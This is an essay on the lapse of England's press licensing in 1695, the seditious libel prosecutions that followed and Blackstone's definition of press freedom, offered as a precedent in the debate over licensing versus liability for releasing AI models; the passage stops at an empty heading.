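# From press licensing to liability after publication: England after 1695 as a model for regulating AI

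## What did England give up in 1695, and why?

A government can control a dangerous act in two basic ways. It can forbid the act until an official gives permission, or it can allow the act and hold people responsible for any harm afterwards. Driving law uses both, since drivers need a licence and can be fined for driving dangerously. When the law requires permission, acting without it is an offence even if no harm follows, and an official can block the act by refusing or failing to answer. When the law relies on punishment, somebody has to find the person responsible after the act and satisfy a court that he did something unlawful.

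For most of the seventeenth century, nobody in England could lawfully print a book until an official had read and approved it, a system known as pre-publication licensing. In 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew the Licensing Act 1662, the statute that required this approval, and it expired that May. The state kept its power to prosecute people for what they had printed, above all for seditious libel, the common-law crime of publishing matter that brings the government or its officers into contempt. In the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone based his definition of press freedom on this arrangement.

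Governments now have a similar choice to make about AI models. They can require developers to get a public authority's approval before releasing a model, or they can rely on liability, letting developers release when they like but imposing damages, fines or criminal punishment if unlawful harm results. England's history can be used to argue that liability is enough. Nobody in power in 1662 thought printing harmless. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) recounts that Charles II's Secretary of State told the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the recent civil war. A generation later Parliament let licensing lapse and left the matter to the courts, and neither the monarchy nor the Church fell. On this argument, a society can stop requiring permission for a technology that frightens it, provided that somebody is held liable for the harm.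 The value of the precedent depends partly on what the Licensing Act did and why the Commons dropped it.

### One book under the Licensing Act

The Act wrote into statute most of a 1637 decree of the Star Chamber, a royal court that Parliament had since abolished. It appears in the Statutes of the Realm as *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, and its twenty-four clauses are easiest to follow when applied to a single book. Suppose that in 1663 a London author has written a treatise, in English, arguing that the Earth moves round the Sun.

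The treatise needs a licenser, and which one depends on its subject. Law books go to the Lord Chancellor or the chief judges, history and affairs of state to a Secretary of State, and heraldry to the Earl Marshal. Everything else, "whether of Divinity Phisick Philosophy" or any other science or art, goes to the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Bishop of London or someone they appoint, unless a university is printing the book within its own limits. A work of astronomy therefore goes to a churchman or his nominee. He may ask for two handwritten copies, including every preface, table and dedication, and he keeps one so that nobody can alter the text without his knowledge. If he approves the book, he certifies that it contains nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the doctrine or discipline of the Church of England, the government, or good manners. The printer must reproduce the certificate at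 the front, with the licenser's name. The Act sets no fee or deadline for licensing, and an author who is refused has no appeal under it.

Each book also had to be entered in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, and the entry gave its holder the sole right to print the work. The register, royal patents for many of the most useful books, and the controls on imports together gave the Company a near-monopoly of the English book trade.

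The Act also restricted who could print the manuscript. It let the number of master printers fall to twenty as printers died, not counting the king's and the universities' own printers, and it let the Archbishop and the Bishop of London choose successors. A master could keep two presses, or three if he had served as Master or Upper Warden of the Company, and he had to give a £300 bond not to print anything unlicensed. A smith forfeited £5 if he forged ironwork for a press without first telling the Company who it was for. The printer had to put his own name on the book and declare the author's name if the licenser asked.

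Suppose the author skipped all this and found a man with a press in a cellar. The Master and Wardens of the Company, or the king's messengers with a warrant from the king or a Secretary of State, could take a constable and search at any hour they chose. Searching the house of a peer, or of anyone outside the book trades, required such a warrant. The searchers could demand to see the licence. If the printer had none, they seized the sheets and brought the offenders before a justice of the peace, who had to commit them to prison until their trial. A convicted printer was barred from his trade for three years, or for life on a second conviction, and the court could add a fine, imprisonment or corporal punishment "not extending to Life or Limb". The offence was printing without a licence, so nobody had to prove that the treatise was false, heretical or dangerous. Lawyers call a legal bar that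 takes effect before publication a prior restraint.

In practice, licensing was much looser than the law required. Kazan (2023), in *Liberating the Press*, a master's thesis on the end of the Act, reports a count by the bibliographer D. F. McKenzie, who examined 458 of the 491 items then known to have been printed in England in 1668. Only 52, about one in nine, carried any form of the required licence. Licensers often did not finish reading submissions, and one, Edmund Bohun, complained that he had to read six or eight hours a day just to keep up. Kazan concludes that the government never aimed to license everything, but used the lack of a licence to act against publications it objected to on other grounds. McKenzie's count strongly supports this conclusion. If it is right, the government lost a way to punish printers in 1695 without having to argue in court about what they had printed, rather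 than a filter on what the nation read.

The Act had always been temporary. It first ran for two years from 10 June 1662, and Parliament extended it in 1664 and 1665. It lapsed in 1679. James II's Parliament revived it for seven years from 24 June 1685 and then until the end of the next session. In 1693 Parliament revived it again, for one year from 13 February and then until the end of the session after that. By the winter of 1694–95 it needed another vote to stay in force.

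### The Commons' reasons

In January 1695 a committee on expiring laws recommended renewing the Licensing Act. The House of Commons rejected the recommendation on 11 February without a counted vote. The Journal of the House of Commons records that members also appointed a committee that day to draft a new bill "for the better Regulating of Printing", a decision that admirers of the episode tend to leave out. Members had therefore not yet decided to stop regulating the press when they rejected the Act.

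The Lords then put the Act back into the bill that continued other expiring laws. On 17 April Edward Clarke, the member for Taunton, reported to the Commons a list of reasons for refusing the Lords' amendment, and the House adopted it. The Lords gave way the next day. The Journal of the House of Commons preserves the full list, which has seventeen numbered reasons and a final unnumbered one. The reasons are grouped by kind below.

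| Kind of objection | Reasons | What the Commons complained of |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and property | 2–8, 10–12 | Patents that forced scholars to buy dear and faulty editions of the classics; imports confined to London, where books might rot while they waited for an inspector; limits on who could print or sell; masters obliged to take on journeymen for whom they had no work |
| Duties that nobody could perform | 13, 14 | Penalties for bookbinders who could not know whether a book was pirated, and for smiths who could not know the purpose of the iron they forged |
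| Search and punishment | 16, 17 | Searches of houses by day or night; penalties at the judges' pleasure |
| The licenser's power | 9, 15 | No fixed price for a licence; a ban on "offensive" books with no definition of the word |
| The Act's uselessness | 1 | Seditious books left to the common law, which could punish them anyway |
| Special favour | Last | An exemption for one printer, John Streater |

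Ten of the eighteen reasons concern the book trade, and some of those are about rules that were almost absurd. The seventh is that a customs officer was not allowed to open a packet of books until a Stationer and a scholar were present, though he could not know that it held books until he had opened it.

Of the Commons' eighteen reasons, only the fifteenth deals directly with what people may say in print. The Act prohibited offensive books without defining what made a book offensive, so if James II, the Catholic king removed by the Revolution of 1688, had kept his throne, books against popery would have counted. (The Journal prints a stray "not" here that reverses the meaning; its editors marked the error.) This is a serious argument, because a power to license passes to whoever governs next. But as the Commons framed it, the fault lay in a vague standard, which better drafting might have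 cured. The third reason touches on the subject when it complains that the Company could block "innocent and useful Books". The ninth objects to what a licence might cost, but not to the need for one. The Commons never claim in the list that anyone has a right to print without permission.

The Commons' first reason matters most for a comparison with liability. They wrote that offenders who printed seditious and treasonable matter were "left to be punished at Common Law, as they may be without that Act". This was slightly inaccurate, because the Act's penalty clause covered anyone in the printing trades who broke any of its articles, including the opening ban on seditious books. Authors outside the trades, however, were left to the common law. The Commons' point was that offenders could already be punished, and licensing added only trouble for people who had done no wrong. They were judging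 liability after publication to be adequate, though they gave the point only one sentence before turning to patents.

### Locke's memorandum

Clarke was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, with whom he had corresponded since 1682. In December 1694 Locke circulated a memorandum against the Act among his Whig allies in Parliament, which Robertson (2020) quotes at length in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*. Much of it concerns the book trade. Locke criticised the "lazy ignorant Company of Stationers", pointed to the cheaper books of the Dutch, and argued that it was absurd for anyone to claim to own the works of ancient authors. He suggested that a bookseller's right to a living writer's book might last 50 or 70 years.

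He began, however, with the licenser's discretion. He wrote that the Act's terms were so general that no book could pass unless it suited the humour of whoever governed Church or state, and that even the motion of the Earth might be found heretical. The Commons made the same complaint in their fifteenth reason, but used popery as the example.

Locke also made an argument that is not in the Commons' list. He knew no reason why a man should not have "liberty to print w'ever he would speak", and answer for breaking the law in print as he would in speech. Gagging someone for fear that he will talk sedition, he argued, is like binding his hands for fear that he will use them violently, and the principle must end in locking up everyone suspected of a future crime. The argument depends entirely on the likeness between printing and speech, so someone who thought that printing a bad sentence did more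 harm than speaking it ever could would not have to accept it.

Locke proposed replacing the licenser with a single rule that no one could print, publish or sell a book, whatever it contained, without the name of its printer or bookseller on it. The person named would answer for anything unlawful in the book as though he were the author, unless he could produce the person he had it from. A reference article from EBSCO similarly describes the proposal as requiring no control of the press beyond a responsible name on each publication. Kazan points out that John Milton had already proposed registering the names of author and printer, or at least the printer's, in *Areopagitica*, his 1644 attack on an earlier licensing order. The Licensing Act itself already obliged printers to put their names to their work, and Locke in effect proposed keeping only that clause.

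Locke had drafted a fairly complete scheme of liability after publication. Such a scheme works only if offenders can be found, and anonymous pamphlets were easy to produce. His rule therefore required every book to name a tradesman, whose shop and stock put him within a court's reach, and made omitting the name an offence in itself. A bookseller could escape liability by identifying the printer, and a printer by identifying the author, so each had a motive to know whom he was dealing with and to keep proof of it. A bookseller who could not pass on the blame would want to read the book before selling it. Booksellers would therefore do some of the licenser's work, since a nervous one could refuse a risky manuscript just as firmly, though the author could then try another shop. A court would decide whether a book was unlawful, judging an existing text under a law that bound everyone, and no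 official would have to see the text beforehand.

The Licensing Act expired in 1695, and its requirement of a printer's name expired with it. England could still punish people for unlawful books, but Parliament had not enacted Locke's rule for identifying them.

### Accident or principle

The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay thought that the expiry of the Act had done more for liberty than Magna Carta or the Bill of Rights, and that the men responsible did not understand what they were doing. He wrote that they objected only to matters of detail, and that on the great question of whether unlicensed printing is on the whole a blessing or a curse, "not a word is said". Many modern scholars have agreed with him. Deazley finds that the Commons' arguments, like most of Locke's, had little to do with freedom of speech. This view is nearly right about the paper that Clarke read out on 17 April,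 and only the fifteenth reason in that paper counts much against it.

Historians who disagree have mostly focused on the people around the paper rather than the paper itself. Raymond Astbury argued in 1978 that Locke's influence helped to bring the Act down, and he traced Locke's memorandum to two works of 1693, a pamphlet in which Charles Blount reused material from Milton and an anonymous petition to Parliament. The petitioner observed that men may speak, preach and write at their peril without a licenser, and asked why they should not print at their peril too. Geoff Kemp went further in 2012, arguing that to people of the time the end of licensing was the liberty of the press. Kemp (2019), in *Locke the Censor, Locke the Anti-Censor*, credits Mark Goldie with showing that Locke thought nobody should censor a book before publication, which corrected an influential reading that he would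 have accepted a replacement Act with some licensing.

Robertson provides the most useful evidence of what members of Parliament thought, which none of the evidence above shows. In 1693 eleven peers protested against leaving all learning to the will of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant Licenser". In January 1694 William Cooke, who sat for Gloucester, told Bohun, by then dismissed as licenser, that one side of the House was "against any restraint of the press". In March 1695 Clarke and his associate John Freke reported to Locke that supporters of the Act were now defending it as a protection for literary property, because property was a popular word and, they wrote, "Licenser is not".

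Private letters are probably a better guide to motive than the list of 17 April. The Commons wrote that list to persuade the Lords, who included bishops and had just voted to keep the Act. Even a member who detested licensing on principle would have been sensible to talk to the bishops about rotting books and the price of Latin authors. But Cooke was speaking of only one side of the Commons. The House held no division on 11 February, so we cannot tell how large that side had become. The House also ordered a new printing bill that day, which counts against the idea that Cooke's side had won the argument. Most likely, Locke, Clarke and a body of Whigs acted on principle and needed the votes of others who cared about patents, searches and prices. Whatever the motives, "accident" is a poor word for a decision that the Commons took in February and defended against the Lords in April.

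Kazan offers a different explanation, which addresses the timing. Nearly all the arguments against licensing were decades old by 1695, and Parliament had heard them from Blount and the petitioner in 1693 but renewed the Act anyway. In Kazan's view, the political economy had changed since then. Members had grown doubtful of the Crown's authority to grant exclusive privileges, and the institutions of public credit founded from 1694 depended on reliable information circulating widely. On this account, the old arguments succeeded because they had become convenient. If Kazan is right, 1695 is a somewhat weaker precedent for regulating AI than it would be if Parliament had compared licensing with liability and judged liability better.

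### The attempts to bring licensing back

Ministers and churchmen went on backing new printing bills for years, and in 1696 Robert Harley, a leading member of the Commons, was close to introducing one. George Ridpath, who wrote and owned a newspaper called the *Flying Post*, sent him a note against it. Ridpath had a stake in the matter, but his argument was practical. Waiting for a licence ruined the market for news, and booksellers made up their losses by printing things that no licenser would pass, which sold better, so licensing might encourage the sedition it was meant to prevent. The *Flying Post* carried on without a licence. Alan Downie, the main target of Robertson's article, attributes the failure to restore licensing chiefly to the government's growing skill with news and propaganda, which he says made it unnecessary. Robertson gives more weight to the arguments against licensing,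 and notes that new editions of Milton's prose, including *Areopagitica*, came out in 1697 and 1698.

The trade was meanwhile becoming harder to bring back under control. The Act had restricted presses to London, York and the two universities. A printer was working in Bristol the month it expired, and by Kazan's figures the number of presses in London rose from about 50 in 1695 to 150 in 1705.

The anonymous *Letter to a Member of Parliament* (1699) made the best case for licensing in these years. It granted that severe penalties for attacks on the established religion would do some good, but objected that they came too late. A licenser, it argued, stops the "Contagion in the very Spring or Fountain", whereas a penal law acts after publication, when the infection may already have spread a long way. Parliament heard versions of this argument for several more years but passed none of the bills.

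## How were authors and printers punished after 1695?

While ministers and bishops repeatedly failed to bring licensing back, the government had to deal with a growing press through the courts. It could still prosecute printers for treason, blasphemy or obscenity, and in 1698 Parliament passed a statute against blasphemy to strengthen the common law. But most of the writing that annoyed ministers involved none of these offences. A paragraph about corruption in the navy, for example, could be prosecuted only as seditious libel, which became the charge that political writers and their printers had most reason to fear.

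### What the Crown had to prove

The prosecutor had to satisfy a jury that the defendant had published the words, and that they meant what the charge claimed. Proving the meaning could take work, because writers hid their targets behind initials and dashes, and the charge had to spell out each hint. The judge decided everything else. According to Phillips (2023), in *The Politics of Libel*, when Lord Mansfield was Lord Chief Justice, from 1756 to 1788, the judge decided whether a text was seditious and malicious. He inferred criminal intent from publication alone, so it did not help writers to tell the jury that they had meant no harm.

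A writer charged with libel could not defend himself by proving that what he wrote was true. Phillips gives the usual reason, that the law punished libels for their tendency to provoke disorder, and a true accusation provokes people as much as a false one. Anderson (1986), in *Seditious Libel*, emphasizes respect for government, which truthful criticism threatened even more than lies did. On either reasoning, the law protected a minister from accusations of bribery even if he had taken bribes. According to Phillips, English courts did not accept truth as a defence to a criminal libel charge until 1843.

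For most serious crimes, a grand jury had to look at the evidence and approve the charge before a trial. In libel cases the Attorney General could skip this step by filing an information ex officio, a charge made on his own authority. The same thing happened in New York, where English libel law applied. John Peter Zenger, a printer who had attacked the royal governor, records in *The Trial of John Peter Zenger* that in 1734 the grand jury did not indict him "as was expected". The colony's attorney general charged him by information instead. At the trial in 1735 the judge refused to hear evidence of truth and told the jury to leave the question of libel to him. The jurors acquitted Zenger anyway, though he had admitted publishing the papers. Juries in England could defy a judge in the same way, because no judge could overturn an acquittal.

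A prosecution could do a good deal of damage without a conviction, because the Attorney General could file an information against a printer and leave it pending for years without bringing it to trial. Harling (2001), in *The Law of Libel and the Limits of Repression, 1790–1832*, describes radical writers and booksellers living under this permanent threat, paying all the legal costs of their cases, and often facing a hostile judge and a packed jury if they were tried.

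Seditious libel was a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine, imprisonment or the pillory. The pillory was a wooden frame that held a man's head and hands for an hour or so in a busy street. A hostile crowd could maim or kill him and a friendly one could celebrate him, so judges could not be sure how severe a sentence they were passing. A printer who was fined stayed in gaol until he paid, while his presses sat idle or someone else ran them.

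Sureties were perhaps the heaviest burden for a man who meant to go on publishing. He had to pledge a large sum for his good behaviour and find friends to pledge more, and they would all lose their money if he offended again within a set number of years. Goff's *Early English Newspapers and the Law* gives the example of Richard Francklin, who published the opposition paper the *Craftsman*. A jury convicted him in December 1731 for criticising a treaty with Spain, and he got a year in prison, a £100 fine and seven years of sureties. For printers who had been in trouble once, sureties in effect brought back the bond required by the Licensing Act.

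### How the crime grew

The historian Philip Hamburger argued in 1985 that the Crown developed the law of seditious libel because it had lost licensing. It now had to prosecute printers for what they printed, and treason was becoming harder to prove because, from 1696, the Crown needed two witnesses and had to allow the accused a lawyer. Robertson, who draws on Hamburger, agrees that the government turned increasingly to libel in these years and that judges such as Sir John Holt, Lord Chief Justice from 1689 to 1710, broadened the offence in some areas.

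Holt's best-known ruling came in 1704, at the trial of John Tutchin, whose paper, the *Observator*, had accused the government of corruption and of mismanaging the navy. Tutchin's lawyers argued that he had libelled nobody because he had named nobody, a reasonable point if a libel is an injury to somebody's reputation. But Holt told the jury that no government could last if writers were free to give the public a low opinion of it, since every government needs that "the people should have a good opinion of it". On this view, an article could be criminal for lowering public trust in the government as a whole, even if no individual could complain of it. The jury convicted Tutchin. He escaped punishment only because a writ for summoning the jury carried the wrong date, and the Crown did not try him again.

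Historians disagree about how much of this was new. In *The Crimes of Seditious Libel and Seditious Speech*, Bird traces the crime to the Star Chamber. He says Holt adopted that court's precedents after the Revolution of 1688 and built from them, case by case, a set of rules peculiar to seditious libel, which Mansfield later revised. Robertson suspects that Bird slightly overstates the novelty of Holt's rulings. The disagreement matters to anyone who takes 1695 as a precedent, because the Commons had told the Lords that the common law could already punish seditious printing. If Hamburger is right, the law they relied on was much weaker than the one Tutchin faced nine years later, because judges had strengthened it without a vote in Parliament.

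### The pillory and the gallows

Daniel Defoe came before the courts the year before Tutchin. In December 1702 he published *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, an anonymous pamphlet in the voice of a high-church zealot who wanted to banish Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England, and hang their preachers. Defoe was a Dissenter himself and meant it as a satire on such zealots. The government offered £50 for his capture and reached him through the man who had carried his manuscript to the press and the printer who had set it. He pleaded guilty in July 1703, probably hoping for mercy. The court fined him 200 marks, about £133, sent him to the pillory three times, and ordered him to stay in Newgate prison until he found sureties for seven years' good behaviour.

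The crowds at the pillory supported Defoe, and his friends sold them a new poem, *A Hymn to the Pillory*, while he stood there. Prison hurt him more than the pillory did, because his brick and tile works failed while he was inside. Robert Harley arranged his release in November, the Crown paid his fine, and Defoe went to work for Harley as a writer and informant. This fits Robertson's view that Harley preferred managing the press to suppressing it. Prison did not turn Defoe against the system, and in 1704 he argued against licensing and for compulsory printers' names, as Locke had done. Twenty years later he wrote that the government "frequently take up both Authors and Printers", and that this was perfectly consistent with the liberty of the press.

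In 1719 John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old printer's apprentice, printed *Vox Populi, Vox Dei*, a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts. A statute passed after the union with Scotland made it treason to maintain in print that the Stuart claimant had a right to the throne. The prosecution did not have to show that any reader had taken up arms. An Old Bailey jury convicted Matthews, and he was executed at Tyburn in November 1719. Robertson, who dates the execution to 1720, calls it the last in England for printing sedition and treason.

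Printers could be executed under licensing too. Anderson describes a worse death from 1663, when the Licensing Act was in force. William Twyn was hanged, disembowelled and quartered for printing a book that endorsed a right of revolution. Executions of printers were rare both before and after 1695, and the worst punishments depended on the law of treason and on how secure the government felt.

### Wilkes and the general warrants

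To punish an anonymous libel, the government had to find out who was responsible, and the end of licensing had made this harder. Under the Act, Secretaries of State had freely issued general warrants, which let their messengers search for seditious papers without saying whom or what they were looking for. Robertson quotes one from early 1662, just before the Act passed, that covered "any house, shop, printing room, chamber, warehouse" and every kind of seditious or unlicensed paper. At the end of May 1695, the government's law officers advised the Archbishop of Canterbury that nobody could now issue a general warrant to search houses for presses, and that searchers would need particular information, given on oath.

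The secretaries went on issuing such warrants anyway, though they became narrower. By the 1760s a "general" warrant usually named the offending work but not the people to be arrested. Lord Halifax signed one in April 1763 after Number 45 of the *North Briton*, an opposition weekly, attacked the King's ministers over the treaty that ended the Seven Years' War. The issue carried no author's name. Halifax's messengers arrested 49 people, including Dryden Leach, a printer who had not printed it. They also arrested the main author, John Wilkes, but the Court of Common Pleas released him within a week because he had parliamentary privilege as a member of Parliament.

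The arrested men then sued. One jury gave £300 to a journeyman printer whom the messengers had held for about six hours and fed on beefsteak and beer. Another gave Wilkes £1,000 against the official who had supervised the search of his house. In 1765 the judges of King's Bench, including Mansfield, declared such warrants illegal. In the same year, in *Entick v. Carrington*, the Court of Common Pleas considered a warrant that did name a suspect, John Entick, a clergyman who wrote for another opposition paper. It held that a warrant to search for and seize the papers of someone accused of seditious libel was illegal. Robertson notes that Lord Camden, who gave the judgment, traced the secretaries' power to issue warrants to the Licensing Act. Officials had kept using that power for seventy years after the Act expired.

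Wilkes himself was still punished. The Commons voted that Number 45 was a seditious libel and that parliamentary privilege did not cover it. He fled to France, and a jury convicted him in his absence. When he came back in 1768, the court sentenced him to 22 months in prison and £1,000 in fines, partly for an obscene poem. But the government could no longer arrest everyone connected with a paper to find out who had written it, and its officers could lose their own money if they tried.

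### A bookseller answers for his shop

In December 1769 the *Public Advertiser*, a London newspaper, printed an insolent open letter to George III by a writer calling himself Junius. Several other publications copied it, including a monthly magazine, the *London Museum*. Someone bought a copy of the magazine at John Almon's bookshop in Piccadilly. Almon had not written or printed the letter. He argued in his defence that the magazine had put his name on its title page without his consent, that his servant had sold the copy without his knowledge, and that he had stopped the sale when he found out what was in it.

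The Attorney General charged Almon ex officio, and he was tried in June 1770, earlier than anyone who had printed the letter. Mansfield told the jury that a sale by a servant in his master's shop was enough to prove that the master had published the work, unless the master produced something to excuse himself. The jury convicted. Almon's punishment was light, a fine of ten marks (less than £7) and sureties for two years, but the rule came close to strict liability, meaning liability even for someone who has taken reasonable care. The prosecution did not have to show that Almon knew or should have known what he was selling. In 1843 Parliament relaxed the rule by letting a defendant escape liability if he proved that he had not authorised the publication and had not been careless.

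Henry Woodfall, who had published the letter first, did better. His jury, drawn from the City of London, found him "guilty of printing and publishing only". The meaning of this verdict was unclear, so the court ordered a new trial, and the Crown eventually dropped the case. Another City jury acquitted John Miller, who had reprinted the letter in his newspaper. The bookseller was thus convicted over a magazine he said he had not read, while the man who first chose to print the letter went free and the identity of its writer, Junius, has never been proved.

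### Who should judge the words

Woodfall's jurors had answered the question Mansfield put to them and refused to go further. By then the dispute over what libel juries could decide was decades old. In *Criminal Libel and the Duty of Juries*, the pamphleteer Joseph Towers argued that if jurors could not judge whether a text was a libel, the English had only as much liberty of the press as the judges of King's Bench chose to allow. He warned that a judge influenced by a corrupt ministry could then punish any book the ministry disliked. The Commons had made a similar complaint in 1695 about the undefined word "offensive". A judge who decided alone whether a book was seditious had much the same discretion as a licenser, except that he used it after publication.

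Mansfield and his supporters replied that judges decided questions of law in other trials, and that if twelve untrained men could settle what counted as a libel, the same pamphlet might be lawful in the City and criminal in Westminster. The Junius trials suggest that this was a real problem. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because the judges' own standard was so broad that writers could get little guidance from it either.

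Parliament sided with juries in the Libel Act 1792, which Charles James Fox introduced and his ally, the barrister Thomas Erskine, had done much to prepare. Its main provision, according to Phillips, let a jury give a general verdict of guilty or not guilty on the whole matter, both law and fact, though the judge could still give the jurors his opinion and directions. Defendants still could not use the truth of what they had published as a defence.

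Government prosecutions for seditious libel continued after the Act, contrary to Goff's claim that it effectively ended them. In December 1792, a few months after it passed, Erskine defended Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* before a jury with its full new powers, and the jury convicted Paine without leaving the box. Phillips finds that the Act did little to reduce the number of seditious libel trials or change their outcomes. Harling dates the real decline later. He finds that libel law was a formidable means of repression between 1790 and 1832, but that the authorities all but abandoned it because it was too unreliable.

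### The stamp tax

Parliament also used taxes to put pressure on the press, which required neither reviewing texts nor convicting anyone. In 1712, while another printing bill was failing in the Commons, it passed a Stamp Act that taxed newspapers and pamphlets by size and also taxed the advertisements that funded them. The *Observator*, which had survived Tutchin's prosecution, closed. Most papers carried on, and their owners soon noticed that the Act taxed longer publications much more lightly. According to Goff, the tax on a single-sheet paper was a penny per copy, but the tax on a paper of a sheet and a half was three shillings for the whole print run. On a thousand copies, that meant three shillings instead of more than £4, so weeklies filled six pages with whatever they could find. Parliament closed the loophole in 1725, and prices went up.

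The tax fell on friendly and hostile papers alike, and Alan Downie suspects that slowing the opposition press was only a secondary aim. It hit cheap papers and their readers hardest. It also created records that prosecutors could use, since London newspapers and pamphlets had to be registered at the Stamp Office. In *The King against E. Topham*, heard by the Court of King's Bench in 1791, the evidence against the newspaper's publisher included a bond he had given that office for the duty on his advertisements. Parliament did not adopt Locke's rule, which required a printer's name on almost everything printed, until 1799.

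### What can be counted

Robertson has counted titles in the English Short Title Catalogue, the standard list of surviving early printed works in English.

| Year | Titles |
|---|---|
| 1670 | 1,434 |
| 1675 | 1,372 |
| 1686 | 1,389 |
| 1687 | 1,457 |
| 1691–94 (yearly average) | 1,749 |
| 1715 | 3,001 |
| 1716 | 2,402 |
| 1717 | 2,258 |
| 1718 | 2,112 |
| 1719 | 2,176 |

Even in 1718, the lowest of the later years, the count was about 50 percent higher than in the four years before the Revolution of 1688. Newspapers grew more than these figures show, because the catalogue counts each newspaper once, regardless of how many issues it published. Robertson cites other counts, in which 64 periodicals published a total of 367 issues in 1642, while only 19 published a total of more than 2,300 in 1710.

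The end of licensing does not explain all of this increase. The average for 1691–94, when the Act was still in force, was already well above the level of the 1680s. From 1694 the law required an election at least every three years, and elections led to more pamphlets. The number of titles began to fall when Parliament changed the interval to seven years in 1716, while the government was also pursuing opposition papers after the Jacobite rising of 1715. Still, Robertson finds that output from 1716 to 1740 stayed far above the usual level before 1695, despite prosecutions and stamp duty.

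Prosecutions are harder to count and interpret. Hansard records that in March 1811 a member of the Commons moved for an account of every ex officio prosecution for libel since January 1801, so that the House could see whether the Attorney General had abused his power. Members evidently did not have the figures. Even a complete list would not show how free the press was, since there might be few prosecutions in a year either because the government left writers alone or because writers were too frightened to offend it.

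The count of titles has a similar weakness, because catalogues leave out any pamphlet that an author dropped, or that a bookseller turned down after hearing what happened to Almon. Historians have to look for self-censorship in other ways. Locke first mentioned his unorthodox book *The Reasonableness of Christianity* in his letters exactly a week after the Licensing Act expired, which Robertson treats as significant. If Locke had been waiting for this, that is evidence that licensing had held back at least one important book. Books withheld after 1695 for fear of libel charges are as hard to trace, though Robertson thinks Francklin's conviction may have kept some opposition writers out of print. Thomas Keymer, in a study of literature and seditious libel, goes further and argues that people in the book trade did not feel freer under the new regime. Robertson thinks Keymer overstates this,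 and the titles support Robertson's view, since authors such as John Toland and Matthew Tindal, who questioned the doctrines and authority of the Church, published works after 1695 that a licenser would certainly have refused.

Many people at the time thought the courts were doing far too little. Barber (2013), in *Why don't those lazy priests answer the book?*, argues against treating the end of licensing as a popular liberation. He finds that many people opposed the press and lobbied enthusiastically for the prosecution of books and authors. They disagreed about whether the government, the Church or the public should start a case, and how much publicity a trial needed to deter others. A grand jury in Middlesex formally complained of Locke's book in 1697, but nobody punished him. Samuel Hilliard tried to bring a private prosecution against a seller of Tindal's *Rights of the Christian Church*.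 It failed, and Robertson suspects that it helped the book to sell. Prosecuting a book usually advertised it, which refusing to license a manuscript had not done.

The Whig pamphleteer John Oldmixon wanted harsher treatment of the press in 1714, but he did not want licensing back. He argued that it was unnecessary because the publishers of pamphlets "are to be come at", meaning that they could be reached, and because the printer and publisher had to answer for an offence as much as the author. Wilkes fled to France, as did Nathaniel Mist, a Jacobite newspaper owner, in 1728 before the government could try him. But Oldmixon was right that printers and booksellers could be reached, since they had shops, stock and apprentices and found it harder to disappear. Under the law of libel the government waited to see which publications harmed it, prosecuted a few, and often made an example of someone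 who had only printed or sold the words.

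## What did Blackstone mean by "no previous restraints", and does his argument hold?

Blackstone thought that the press was free under this system. He published the fourth and final volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* in 1769, when he was a member of Parliament known for his lectures on law at Oxford. He became a judge the following year. In the chapter on offences against the public peace, he set out the law of libel much as Mansfield applied it, including the rule that truth was no defence to a criminal charge. Truth was a defence to a civil suit for damages because, in Blackstone's view, a true accusation caused no private injury. He had to explain how the press could be free if the government could imprison a writer for a true statement.

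Blackstone wrote that the liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*). The only previous restraint he describes is that of a licenser. This liberty does not include freedom from punishment for criminal matter after it is published. Anyone may publish any opinion he likes, but if he publishes something "improper, mischievous, or illegal", he must take the consequences.

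### The argument behind the definition

Blackstone gave several reasons for his definition, though lawyers often quote it without them. He wrote that licensing subjects everyone's opinions to one man's prejudices and makes the licenser the "arbitrary and infallible judge of all controverted points in learning, religion, and government". He was objecting to unchecked power, and the objection would hold even if the licenser usually decided well. It fits the Act of 1662, which gave a refused author no appeal.

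A trial, by contrast, comes after the writer has acted. The court judges a finished text and punishes the writer only if it finds, "on a fair and impartial trial", that the text has a pernicious tendency. Blackstone argued that this leaves the writer's will free and punishes only the abuse of it. But a burglar's will is free in the same sense until someone arrests him, so his argument does not show that a law against criticising ministers leaves the press free. A trial in 1769 was also closer to licensing than Blackstone suggested because, as Towers complained, a single judge still decided whether the words were criminal. It still differed from licensing in that the judge sat in public, people had already read the text, and a jury could defy him.

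Blackstone's last reason is that punishment would make licensing unnecessary. The only plausible argument for licensing, he wrote, had been that it was necessary to prevent the "daily abuse" of the press. That argument would lose all its force once "a seasonable exertion of the laws", meaning timely prosecutions, had shown that nobody could abuse the press without being punished. He added that the press could never serve a good purpose under an inspector. This is an exaggeration, since English printers produced plenty of useful books while the Licensing Act was in force.

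Blackstone's claim that timely prosecutions stop people from abusing the press is about deterrence, and it can be false. We can tell whether a licenser has arbitrary power by reading the statute, but we have to look at how people behave to tell whether prosecutions deter them. For Blackstone to be right, the government has to find those responsible, convict them and punish them heavily enough, and other people have to expect the same treatment and care about it. If any of this fails, the old case for licensing survives. Punishing an author does nothing for readers who have already caught what the anonymous *Letter* of 1699 called a contagion, so Blackstone's reply works only if fear of punishment keeps most books that would spread it from being published.

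Events in Blackstone's own time gave his argument little support. Junius's letter to the King appeared in the same year as Blackstone's fourth volume, and the government failed to punish its writer or its first printer. Blackstone could have replied that deterrence does not require catching everyone. That is fair, but it is a weaker claim than the one he made. It suits the "daily abuse" he was writing about, because one unpunished pamphlet does limited damage and the government can still hope to deter the next.

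Blackstone also borrowed a comparison from Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, though he credited it only to "a fine writer on this subject". A man may keep poisons in his closet but may not sell them as cordials, which were medicinal drinks, and likewise he may hold harmful opinions but may not spread them. The comparison helps Blackstone less than he supposed. Selling poison as a cordial is a fraud on the buyer, whereas the law of seditious libel punished writers who told their readers the truth. Hanging the seller may also save later customers, but it comes too late for the first one to drink the poison, who could have been saved if somebody had checked the bottles before they were sold.

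### Who disagreed with him

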